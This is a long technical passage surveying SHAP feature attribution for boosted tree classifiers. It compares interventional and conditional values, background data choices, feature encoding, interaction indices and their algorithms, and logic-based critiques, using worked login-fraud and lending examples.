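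*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) warns of the opposite mistake. If fairness requires a model to ignore a feature, and the model does ignore it, a nonzero conditional value could still persuade an auditor that the model is sensitive to that feature. Conditional values can also understate direct use. If the login model used only the country, the country would get 0.7 and the device 0.3. With the same split, a lender whose model used only a protected trait could point out that 30 percent of the attribution went to a harmless feature.

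A reader who doesn't know which SHAP variant produced the values cannot tell these situations apart, because 0.7 and 0.3 are also the interventional values of a model that adds 1.4 to the margin for a new device and 0.6 for a new country.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee approximated their conditional payoff by treating the features as independent, which in effect gives interventional values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model, and developed ways to estimate the conditional values instead. Later that year, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defended the approximation and argued that the conditional definition was wrong.

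They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what one input does, we set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x), to distinguish it from conditioning on X = x. If we condition on a login coming from a new country, we also learn something about the device, so the average output among such logins combines the influence of both. Inside the program, changing one input has no effect on the others, so the expected output after setting some of them is the interventional payoff.

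Janzing and colleagues supported this with experiments on linear models, in which interventional estimates came closer to the correct attributions than conditional ones. However, they defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is the interventional value. The experiments therefore show that interventional values can be estimated accurately, but not that they are the right attributions. The case for them rests on the causal argument, which applies only if the question is about the program.

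Sundararajan and Najmi criticise conditional values for a different reason, which is that they can give credit to features the model never uses. Their Dummy axiom requires that a feature get zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Shapley's theorem guarantees zero only for a player that never changes the payoff v, and in the device-only model the country changes the conditional payoff without changing the output. In their test on 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used three of ten measurements, but the other seven all received credit.

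They also found a practical problem with computing conditional values straight from the data. Few cases share the same value of a continuous feature, such as a payment amount to the cent. If every value in a case is unique, knowing any one of them identifies the case, and the payoff jumps to the full output. The first feature in the order then gets all the credit, so after averaging over orders, every feature gets the same amount, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this. Averaging over similar cases avoids the problem, but the values then depend on how similar the cases have to be.

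Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. To test the first, they trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This is close to guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's interventional value is how much the score falls when that feature is set to its mean. The experiment still shows a problem with the conditional ranking, which places some features near the top that have little or no effect on the score.

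For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. But the researchers got similar results with interventional values after switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. This approach took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

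Both experiments used linear models, and boosted trees may behave differently. The distinction is still useful for high-stakes decisions. An analyst who asks why the classifier gave a login a high score, or an applicant who asks why a lender's model rejected them, is asking about the model, and interventional values fit that question better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends them as the default for tabular data, with conditional values as a supplement where the correlation is structural. A question about what can be inferred from the score about a person's protected traits is partly about the data, and it cannot be answered with interventional values.

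*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) observes that "interventional" SHAP leaves out real-world causal relations between features, and proposes a variant that includes them. In the device-only model, suppose that moving abroad leads people to buy a new phone, and that this accounts for the whole correlation. Setting the country to new then raises the chance of a new device to 80 percent, and the causal values are 0.7 for the device and 0.3 for the country. If the device influenced the country instead, the values would be 1 for the device and 0 for the country. An analyst therefore needs to know which features influence which, and nobody is likely to know that for hundreds of columns of fraud data.

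### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on combinations of values that could not exist. To explain a 22-year-old borrower's score, it may combine the borrower's age with a 30-year credit history copied from another row. The tree ensemble still returns a margin based on the leaves this combination reaches, even though no similar case shaped the values of those leaves.

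The effect is easiest to see when two features are perfectly correlated. Suppose that 50 of 100 logins have both a new device and a new country, and the other 50 have neither. For each real login, three different models then give the same margin.

| Model | Interventional values (device, country) | Conditional values (device, country) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 if the device is new | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 if the country is new | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
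| 2 if both are new | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Interventional SHAP distinguishes the models only by their outputs on logins that have never happened. Those differences are irrelevant to someone auditing last year's decisions, and the conditional values are arguably more sensible for that purpose. The differences start to matter when a customer first travels abroad with an old phone, because only the model that uses the country will flag the login.

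Janzing and colleagues answer the objection by separating a person's real features from the numbers someone types into the program. No 22-year-old has a 30-year credit history, but the program accepts that combination, and its response is part of how it works. This is a fair account of what interventional values describe, but it does not show that the response is meaningful, since training included no such inputs.

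The artificial inputs also make deception possible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and on Kernel SHAP, a sampling method that fills in features in a similar way. The attacked classifier discriminates on real cases but follows a harmless rule on the artificial ones, so its explanations make it look fair. A lender's own developers have little use for this attack, but an outside auditor should not rule it out.

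Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs in principle, but an analyst has to estimate how the unknown features depend on the known ones for every coalition, usually with a second model. Errors in that model enter the explanation, so someone has to check the model too.

Two other approaches reduce the conflict. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the values of dependent features and explaining the prediction by groups. In the 100-login example, device and country together get 1.2 under all the variants, so reporting 1.2 for "unfamiliar device and location" avoids the dispute but gives less detail. Chen and colleagues suggest rebuilding the model on independent features, since interventional and conditional values then agree. This is attractive for a new model but helps little with one already in use.

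### Compared with what?

Interventional values also depend on the background data. The simplest background is a single reference case, from which unknown features take their values. Sundararajan and Najmi favour this choice because they can prove a uniqueness result for it. The next table shows explanations of the same login against each possible reference, using the earlier model that requires both a new device and a new country.

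| Reference login | Share of the 100 logins | Device | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device and new country | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| New device only | 10% | 0 | 2 |
| New country only | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Average over all 100 | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When the reference is a login from a new device at home, only the country differs, so it gets all the credit. The interventional values are averages over the four kinds of reference, weighted by how common each is. If the background contains only the 60 logins with a margin of 0, both values become 1 and the base value falls from 0.8 to 0.

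None of these numbers is wrong. A background of all traffic helps explain why a login scored higher than usual, and a background of accepted logins helps explain why the service blocked this one and let others through. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats this dependence on the background as a fault only if the analyst hides the background or presents the result as the only possible one.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which also reports fraud analysts' ratings of several variants, lists less obvious backgrounds that draw each column separately, draw values uniformly between set limits, or search for altered cases with a different outcome. Drawing columns separately breaks the relations among the unknown features too, so it produces even more impossible cases. Uniform draws make a rare transaction amount as likely as a common one.

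Doubling the number of background rows halves the variance of the estimate but doubles the computing time. With a small random sample, the values vary from run to run. Filom and colleagues cite a recommendation of 100 to 1,000 rows in the shap package's documentation. For symmetric trees, as in CatBoost, their algorithm avoids this trade-off by using counts from the entire training set to calculate the interventional values for every leaf in advance and storing them in tables. For a model of 1,000 trees trained on 10 million rows of physics data, building the tables took 51 seconds, and explaining 100 cases then took less than a tenth of a second.

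### Binning and recoding

SHAP divides credit among columns, and an engineer decides how to define them. Changing a column's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the interventional SHAP values if the model's thresholds change to match. But merging values or splitting a feature over several columns can change them substantially.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) tested this on ACS Income, a dataset for predicting income from American census surveys. Replacing exact age with five or ten age bands moved age by as much as 20 places in some individuals' feature rankings. Banding removes age differences within each band, so part of what distinguished a 22-year-old from a 28-year-old may disappear or shift to correlated columns such as education. If a lender's use of age is under scrutiny, a seemingly technical choice of bands could therefore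 move age out of the top few reasons for a refusal.

Splitting a feature into two columns can change the credit without changing any score. Suppose a model adds 2 to the margin only when a login has both a new device and the country signal. Compared with a login that has neither, the device and the country each get a credit of 1. Now suppose the data store the country signal in two columns that always agree, and the model requires both. Each of the three columns gets 2/3, so the device loses a third of its credit and the country's total rises to 4/3. The calculation also includes impossible logins in which the two country columns contradict each other.

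The same problem arises with one-hot encoding, which turns a category such as occupation into a separate yes-or-no column for each value. The columns' SHAP values do not necessarily add up to the SHAP value the original category would have had, as the 4/3 shows. Treating the columns as a single player from the start avoids this problem. Filom and colleagues note that the Owen value, an extension of Shapley's rule to players who belong to groups, can also recover the category's interventional value.

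### What a report of SHAP values must state

A chart labelled only "SHAP values" doesn't show how most of these choices were made, and the software's defaults can determine them without the user noticing. XGBoost's built-in function computes path-dependent values, whereas the shap package computed interventional values by default when Filom and colleagues described it. Two analysts who both follow the manual could therefore report different quantities for the same model.

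*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. For a boosted classifier, the most important items are the output being explained (margin or probability), the definition and grouping of the features, the value function, and the source and size of the background data. The checklist also covers the computation method, any approximation error, and known problems such as correlated features. The survey's example for a credit model takes only a short paragraph, which specifies 14 columns, interventional values and 1,000 reference rows from the training data, with a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

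For the login model that requires both features, one sentence would be enough: "Interventional SHAP values of the margin, in log-odds, computed exactly against all 100 logins, with new device and new country as two yes-or-no columns whose correlation is 0.6." With that sentence, an auditor can reproduce the SHAP value of 0.6 for each feature and knows that it is relative to all traffic, not to accepted logins. The auditor also knows that a column the model never uses would get zero, however closely it correlated with the scores. But a zero for one login does not prove that the model ignores the column, because a column the model uses can also get zero, for example when its effects cancel out.

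## Feature interactions and what one number per feature hides

An auditor who can reproduce every SHAP value for a login may still not know which rule the model follows. For example, the original login model gives a margin of 2 if the device and the country are both new and 0 otherwise. An additive model of the same traffic computes its margin as 1.5 × device + 1.5 × country − 1, where each feature is 1 if new and 0 if not.

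| Login | Login model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| New device and new country | 2 | 2 |
| New device only | 0 | 0.5 |
| New country only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |
| Average (base value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a login with both features, the two models have the same margin, base value and SHAP values, which are 0.75 for each feature. In the additive model, a new device adds 1.5 to the margin and half of all logins have one, so a new device puts a login 0.75 above the average.

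Suppose the service reviews every login with a margin above 0.25. If the customer had used the old phone, the login model's margin would have dropped to 0 and the login would have gone through. The additive model's margin would have dropped only to 0.5, so the service would still have reviewed the login. An analyst therefore can't tell from the SHAP values whether advising the customer to use the old phone next time would be correct.

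The models differ in their interactions. In the login model, a new device matters only if the country is new too, while in the additive model it always adds 1.5. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per feature combines main effects with interactions, so an individual explanation doesn't separate the two.

### Pairwise interaction values

To measure an interaction between features i and j, we can compare the effect of learning i when j is already known with its effect when j is unknown:

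∇ᵢⱼ(S) = [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a coalition of other known features, which is empty when there are only two features. In the login model, learning that the device is new raises the expected margin from 1 to 2 if the country is known and from 0.5 to 1 if it isn't, so the joint term is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. In the additive model, the increase is 0.75 in both cases, so the joint term is 0.

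With more features, the pairwise SHAP interaction value is an average over all coalitions of the others. Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, write it as

φᵢⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (2(n − 1)!) × ∇ᵢⱼ(S)

The 2 in the denominator splits each joint term equally between the two features. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its share of these joint terms. SHAP's documentation describes the result as a matrix for each prediction, with main effects on the diagonal and interactions elsewhere. Each row adds up to the feature's ordinary SHAP value.

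| Row of the matrix | Device column | Country column | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login model, device | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Login model, country | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Additive model, device | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Additive model, country | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

SHAP's interaction matrix splits the joint effect of two features equally between two cells, so a single cell is easy to misread. A cell value of 0.25, which appears in SHAP's example notebook for XGBoost, means a joint effect of 0.5. The R function *sv_interaction* doubles the off-diagonal values before plotting, so one analyst can report 0.25 and another 0.5 for the same interaction.

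The term "main effect" can also mislead. In the login model, a new device alone doesn't change the margin, but its main effect is 0.5 because half of the logins from new devices also come from a new country. Subtraction doesn't answer the customer's question either. Removing the device's main effect and the whole joint term gives 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is the expected margin when the device is unknown, but the margin with the old phone would be 0.

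### Where the joint effects go

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, work out what ordinary SHAP values do with interactions of any size. One can write any model as a constant plus a term for each feature, each pair, each triple and so on:

f(x) = f∅ + Σ fᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

There are many ways to do this for the same model, but each value function corresponds to exactly one of them. For the login with both features, the login model's terms are 0.5 for the constant, 0.5 for the device, 0.5 for the country and 0.5 for the pair, which add up to 2. The SHAP value of feature i is then

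φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

where the sums run over the pairs and triples that contain i. Every joint term goes in equal parts to the features involved. This is why models with different terms can have the same SHAP values. It also means that a feature can get zero while taking part in several strong interactions. If logging in at night has a joint term of 0.8 with a new device and −0.8 with a night-shift worker's account, and no main effect, its SHAP value for a login with all three features is 0.

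One number per feature loses nothing when the model is a generalized additive model (GAM), which is a sum of one curve per feature with no joint terms. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP values recover these curves exactly, however strongly the features correlate, while conditional values do so only if the features are independent. To check this, they trained a GAM on American census data about commuting and computed SHAP values with Kernel SHAP, a sampling method. The values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

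A boosted ensemble whose trees make only one split each is a generalized additive model (GAM), since no leaf depends on two features. Deeper trees can model interactions, and these seem to be substantial in practice. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) estimated that interactions made up 50 to 70 percent of the explained effect in XGBoost models on six public datasets. These figures are probably somewhat high, because Oh summed absolute differences for individual background rows, and the steps in a tree model can make even an additive feature look interactive on a single row.

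### Three or more features

The general tool for larger groups is the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999. For a group S and a coalition T of other features, it starts from

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L)

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S. For a pair, this is the ∇ above. For a triple, it measures how much the interaction between two of the features changes when the third becomes known. The index averages this over all T:

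I(S) = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! × Δ_S(T)

A payment model might give a margin of 8 if the device, the country and the payee are all new, and 0 otherwise. A margin of 8 is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Each feature is new half the time, independently of the others. The expected margin is 1 when nothing is known about the payment, 2 when one feature is known to be new, 4 when two are, and 8 when all three are. The exact decomposition of that 8 has a constant of 1, plus 1 for each feature, 1 for each pair and 1 for the triple.

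The interaction index for device and country is 1.5, the average of their joint effect when the payee is unknown (1) and when it is known (2). The indices for all single features, pairs and the triple add up to 12.5, but the base value and the margin differ by only 7 points. The total is too large because the index for a single feature is its ordinary SHAP value, and the SHAP values alone already add up to 7.

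Several methods correct this, and they give different answers.

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 2.33 | | | 7 |
| Shapley interaction index | 2.33 | 1.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | 0.83 | 1.5 | | 7 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 0.83 | 1.5 | | 7 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, up to pairs | 1 | 1.33 | | 7 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

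Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values use the interaction index for groups of n features and adjust the values for smaller groups so that all of them sum to the same total as the SHAP values. They are the SHAP values when n = 1, the pairwise interaction values when n = 2, and the exact decomposition when n equals the number of features. Under the same conditions as for GAMs, n-Shapley values recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features.

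*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) assigns one number to each feature and to each group of features up to a chosen size, so that the numbers for the features and groups within any coalition add up as closely as possible to its payoff. It fits these numbers by weighted least-squares regression, with the sums required to be exact for the empty and full coalitions. When only single features are included, the solution is the SHAP values.

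Tsai and colleagues argue that the choice of interaction index matters because Shapley's axioms determine a unique formula for single features but allow many for interactions. Their example is a team of 11 people with a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and friction between each pair reduces output by 0.1 units. One would expect an interaction of about −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. The Shapley interaction index gives 0, and the Shapley–Taylor index gives +0.1, which would suggest that the people help one another. These two indices are sensitive to the jump in output when a second person joins. A fraud rule that fires only above a certain number of warning signs has a similar jump, so a report of interactions should state which index it uses.

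### Interactions between correlated features

Interaction values depend on the value function even more than SHAP values do. The next table uses the earlier 100 logins in which the two features are correlated, and gives the whole joint term for a login that has both.

| Value function | Login model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.8 | 0 |
| Conditional | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Path-dependent, one tree that tests the device first | 0.2 | −0.45 |

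Only the interventional values show that the additive model has no interaction. The conditional values are negative because knowing one feature already provides most of the information the other would add. That overlap comes from the data, since the formula for the margin has no joint term. For the login model, interventional and conditional SHAP both assign 0.6 to each feature, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the features reinforce each other.

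The path-dependent result matters most in practice, because XGBoost's built-in function computes path-dependent interaction values. The function can return an interaction of −0.45 between two features even when the model only adds their effects, if one tree splits on both. An analyst who wants to know how the model combines its inputs should use interventional interaction values.

### Computing interactions in tree ensembles

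Without the shortcuts for trees, interaction values take far more computation than SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing them by sampling, with low noise, would have taken more than three years of processor time for their kidney-disease data.

For trees, the product form of a leaf's contribution makes things much easier. Learning feature i multiplies the contribution by a factor qᵢ, so if R_T is the contribution when coalition T is known, the joint effect of i and j is

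R_T × (qᵢ − 1) × (qⱼ − 1)

A larger group has one such bracket for each member. In the original login tree, the leaf with the value 2 starts with a contribution of 0.5. Both factors are 2, so each bracket is 1 and the joint effect is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, as before. A feature that isn't on the path has a factor of 1, which makes its bracket zero. Features can interact only if some path from root to leaf tests them all, so trees of depth six cannot produce an interaction among seven features.

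Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, used this structure in TreeSHAP-IQ, the first efficient algorithm for exact path-dependent interactions of any size in tree ensembles. It extends the polynomials of Linear TreeShap and goes through each tree once per prediction. For groups of s features out of n, its running time is of the order

T × L × D × C(n − 1, s − 1)

with T trees, L leaves per tree and depth D. The last factor is the number of groups of size s that contain a given feature. With 50 features it is 49 for pairs and 1,176 for triples. For an ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves and depth six, this means about 9 million steps for all pairs and 226 million for all triples, compared with 192,000 for single features. The algorithm is part of the Python package shapiq, which offers Shapley values, the Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values (under the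 name k-SII) for trees.

TreeSHAP-IQ can also compute interventional interactions, but the amount of computation then grows with the number of background rows. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, derived an exact method based on interventional TreeSHAP that needs only one pass over a tree's nodes for each interaction.

The quadrature method that XGBoost adopted in 2026 saves time by considering only groups of features that occur together on a path. In the 500-tree example, the extra factor falls from 49 to at most 6 for pairs and from 1,176 to at most 36 for triples. On a CPU, Wettenstein and colleagues found that it computed pairwise interactions 3.8 to 58 times faster than the older XGBoost code, with a median of about 13. For 100 people and an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 16, the time fell from 32.5 seconds to 2.4.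 On a GPU, the new code was slower than the old for three of the 11 ensembles they could compare. Among Python implementations, it computed third-order interactions 19 to 26 times faster than TreeSHAP-IQ, and interactions among six features about 1,200 times faster on one ensemble.

### Too many numbers to read

Interactions between pairs of features can now be computed fairly quickly, but the output is still hard to use. A model with 50 features has 50 SHAP values per prediction, but 1,225 pairs of features and 19,600 triples. Features can interact only if they share a path in a tree, which rules out some of these combinations, but an ensemble with 32,000 leaves, each involving up to 15 pairs, could still include every pair many times.

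The obvious remedy is to show only the largest terms, and Muschalik and colleagues give examples where this works well. In a model of Californian house prices, longitude and latitude each had a large SHAP value. With interactions included, most of latitude's contribution moved to its interaction with longitude, which makes sense because latitude alone does not identify a place. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, the loan amount strongly affected the prediction only through its interactions with the instalment rate and the duration of the loan. Muschalik and colleagues computed this applicant's interactions for groups of up to seven features and found that they weakened at five and were almost absent at six and seven.

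That was one applicant in a dataset with 20 features, so it doesn't show that large groups rarely matter. Small terms can also have a large combined effect. If 1,200 pairs contribute 0.002 each in the same direction, they shift the margin by 2.4, more than any single feature in the login examples. A chart of the top ten interactions should include the sum of everything it leaves out. Muschalik and colleagues call for user studies to test whether people understand a model better when they see its interactions.

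### The same interaction value, opposite logic

An interaction value gives the strength and sign of a joint effect, but different mechanisms can produce the same value. Oh compares an OR rule with an AND rule. If we apply them to logins, each rule outputs 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. A new device and a new country are again independent and equally common.

- Under the OR rule, either feature is enough for an alert. A login with both has the payoffs 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with either feature known, and 1 with both. The joint term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25.
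- Under the AND rule, an alert needs both. A login from a new device in a familiar country has the payoffs 0.25 with nothing known, 0.5 with the device known, 0 with the country known, and 0 with both. The joint term is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

The device's main effect is 0.25 and its SHAP value is 0.125 in both cases, so its entire row of the interaction matrix is the same. But under the OR rule the new device is redundant because the new country would trigger the alert anyway, while under the AND rule the new device can't trigger the alert because the country is familiar. The only visible difference is in the country's SHAP value, which is 0.125 under the OR rule and −0.375 under the AND rule.

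To separate such cases, Oh's method runs the model on four inputs for each feature and background row: the case, the background row, the case with this feature's value taken from the background row, and the background row with this feature's value taken from the case. The outputs give the feature's effect on its own, its effect when combined with the case's other feature values, and the effect of all the other features. The method averages these effects over the background rows and then assigns one of six labels.

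| Label | How the feature acts in this prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | No relevant effect | A column the model ignores |
| Standalone | The same effect alone and in context | New device in the additive model |
| Amplified | A stronger effect in context | New device with a new country in the login model |
| Redundant | Other features already supply the effect | New device with a new country under the OR rule |
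| Gated | Another feature switches the effect off or weakens it | New device in a familiar country under the AND rule |
| Reversed | The opposite effect in context | New device that lowers the score after a reported phone theft |

To test the labels, Oh fitted random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks to data from artificial functions with known logic. A simple rule based on a feature's main effect and pairwise interaction never told redundant and gated cases apart, while Oh's labels were right for 74 percent of the redundant cases and 76 percent of the gated ones. When the simple rule also used the sign of the partner's effect, its overall accuracy was 91 to 94 percent, higher than the new method's. Knowing the partner isn't necessary, however. Oh also applied the new method's labelling rules to n-Shapley values, using the summed attributions of all the other features, and they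 were 84 to 91 percent accurate, depending on the exact rule and the model. With TreeSHAP interaction values, accuracy was 77 to 81 percent. A full set of Shapley quantities therefore contains most of the information, but someone has to combine them in the right way.

Features with almost the same SHAP value can act in different ways. Oh tested this on random forests trained on four real datasets: medical insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle rentals. Oh took 60 predictions from each, kept the features with a clear label for how they acted, and looked for pairs whose SHAP values had the same sign and differed by at most 10 percent. Between 45 and 57 percent of these pairs, depending on the dataset, had different labels. In two wines, for example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted on its own in one and was amplified by other features in the other.

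This evidence is indirect for boosted trees because the four models were random forests. The comparison also covers only 812 of 3,360 entries, because Oh left out inactive features and uncertain labels. The labels depend on the smallest effect the user considers relevant. Labels on the fitted models matched those on the true functions about 95 percent of the time when that threshold was a tenth of the output's standard deviation, but only 60 to 70 percent of the time when it was a hundredth. The method ignores correlations when it replaces features, and it is much slower than TreeSHAP. Oh did not test whether the labels help people make decisions. Still, the result makes it hard to defend the common practice of treating two features with equal bars in a SHAP chart as if they played equal roles.

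### Checks across many predictions

Interactions are easier to notice across many predictions than in one. A SHAP dependence plot shows each case as a dot, with the feature's value on one axis and its SHAP value on the other. In the login model, a new device has a SHAP value of 0.75 if the country is new and 0.25 if it isn't, so the dots for new devices form two clusters. In the additive model, they all lie at 0.75. The dots scatter because, by Bordt and von Luxburg's formula, a feature's SHAP value includes its share of every joint term and so varies with the other features. Colouring the dots by a second feature can reveal which feature it interacts with.

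With interventional values, vertical scatter in a SHAP dependence plot reliably indicates interaction, because an additive model would put all dots on one curve. Path-dependent and conditional values can scatter for other reasons when features correlate. The plot also becomes hard to read when a feature interacts with several others, because each dot's colour can show only one of them.

Friedman's H-statistic gives one number for each pair of features over a whole dataset. It uses partial dependence, the average output when we set one or two features to chosen values and leave the rest as they are in the data. H² is the share of the variance in the two-feature partial dependence that the sum of the two one-feature partial dependences does not explain. In the login model with independent features, the total variance is 0.75, of which the interaction contributes 0.25, so H² is 1/3. In the additive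 model, H² is 0.

In Oh's tests, H² ranked the truly interacting pairs at the top for the artificial functions themselves and for random forests, but for XGBoost only 54 percent of its top-ranked pairs were correct. One possible reason is that H² is a ratio, so two features with hardly any effect can score highly if the little effect they have is joint. Averaging the size of TreeSHAP interaction values over many cases put the true pairs first in every test, so it seems the better way to rank interactions in a boosted classifier.

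In Oh's description of work by Herbinger and colleagues, regional explanations divide the data into regions within which interactions change a feature's effect only a little. The login model needs just two regions, since a new device adds 2 to the margin for logins from a new country and nothing for all others. Oh's insurance model suggests a similar division. For seven smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, the other features raised the effect of smoking by an average of 7,198 dollars, while for smokers below 30 they lowered it by an average of 8,804. An auditor can check a statement like "smoking costs more above an index of 30" without knowing what a Shapley value is. But the number of regions can grow quickly, since dividing on ten yes-or-no features could produce 1,024 of them.

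Shapley-based methods can recover strong interactions between pairs of features. In Oh's tests on XGBoost models with eight features, about 91 percent of the top-ranked pairs in individual predictions were correct with TreeSHAP interaction values, and 94 percent with n-Shapley values. In a test with 200 features and five pairs that truly interacted, TreeSHAP-IQ found 74 percent of the pairs. Interactions among larger groups of features are harder to recover if the payoffs come from sampling. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard patterns that depend on several features at once. With enough samples, they could measure a three-feature pattern precisely but only detect a seven-feature one, and small samples produced false effects in smaller groups of features. Thies and colleagues found that a correction based on sampled coalitions could make estimates of higher-order interactions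 worse, and they recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 features.

People are likely to miss interactions that could be computed exactly but appear in no standard chart. These are most of the 1,225 pairs, nearly all of the triples, and any strong effect confined to a few cases, which disappears in an average. An analyst with a few minutes per alert will not search for them, so a more realistic improvement is to add the strongest joint term to each alert. The explanation for the login model would then read "new device 0.5, new country 0.5, both together 0.5", and the one added number is enough to distinguish it from the additive model.

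## Whether SHAP values tell how the model would behave

Adding the strongest joint term to an alert gives the analyst a finer breakdown of the score, but nothing beyond a breakdown. Analysts and customers often also want to know which features were enough to trigger the alert whatever the others were, or which change would have prevented it. Many people read SHAP values as answers to these questions too, assuming that the top feature decided the case or that lowering a feature with a positive SHAP value would lower the score.

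### A feature that settles the output and gets zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a small tree with two yes-or-no features to show the problem. If feature 1 is on, the output is always 1. If feature 1 is off, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is on and −0.5 when feature 2 is off. Each feature is on half the time, independently of the other.

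When both features are on, the model outputs 1. Feature 1 being on is enough to guarantee this output, so switching feature 2 off would not change it. Yet the SHAP values are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2. These values come from payoffs of 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 1.25 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known.

| Order of revealing | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
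|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Feature 2 first | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding feature 1 first rules out the output of −0.5, which raises the expectation. Adding it second, when feature 2 is already known to be on, rules out the output of 1.5 and lowers the expectation by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. Path-dependent, interventional and conditional SHAP all give these values because the features are independent.

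*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the outputs −0.5 and 1.5 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α can be any number except zero. Feature 1 still gets a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 gets α, so the SHAP value of the feature that makes no difference can be arbitrarily large.

These examples assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, and the exact zero depends on this assumption. If feature 2 is on in 30 percent of cases, the values in the original tree become 0.1 for feature 1 and 0.35 for feature 2. The misleading order holds more widely, since feature 2 gets the larger value as long as it is on in fewer than three quarters of cases.

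### Two meanings of importance

The critics' argument uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. In the small tree, the only abductive explanation is feature 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant.

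*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value while a relevant one gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the examples to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes. It also proves that a minimal adversarial example, meaning a smallest set of feature changes that alters the prediction, never includes an irrelevant feature. A fraudster guided by the small tree's SHAP values would change feature 2 first, which would not alter the prediction.

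The examples don't show that SHAP divides the output wrongly, because the SHAP values satisfy their definition. They add up to 0.25, the amount by which the output exceeds the average. Giving feature 2 some credit is also reasonable, since someone who doesn't know feature 1 should expect a higher output on learning that feature 2 is on. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the objection that SHAP and their own criterion are simply two different measures of importance. They answer that a feature should get no importance if it plays no part in keeping or changing the prediction. But this is a further requirement on what "importance" means, and it isn't among Shapley's axioms.

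But if we accept the reply that importance need not mean sufficiency, we can't conclude that a feature with a SHAP value of zero was unimportant to the decision, or that the value of the top feature in a chart made a difference. An analyst with a queue of alerts is most likely to draw these two conclusions.

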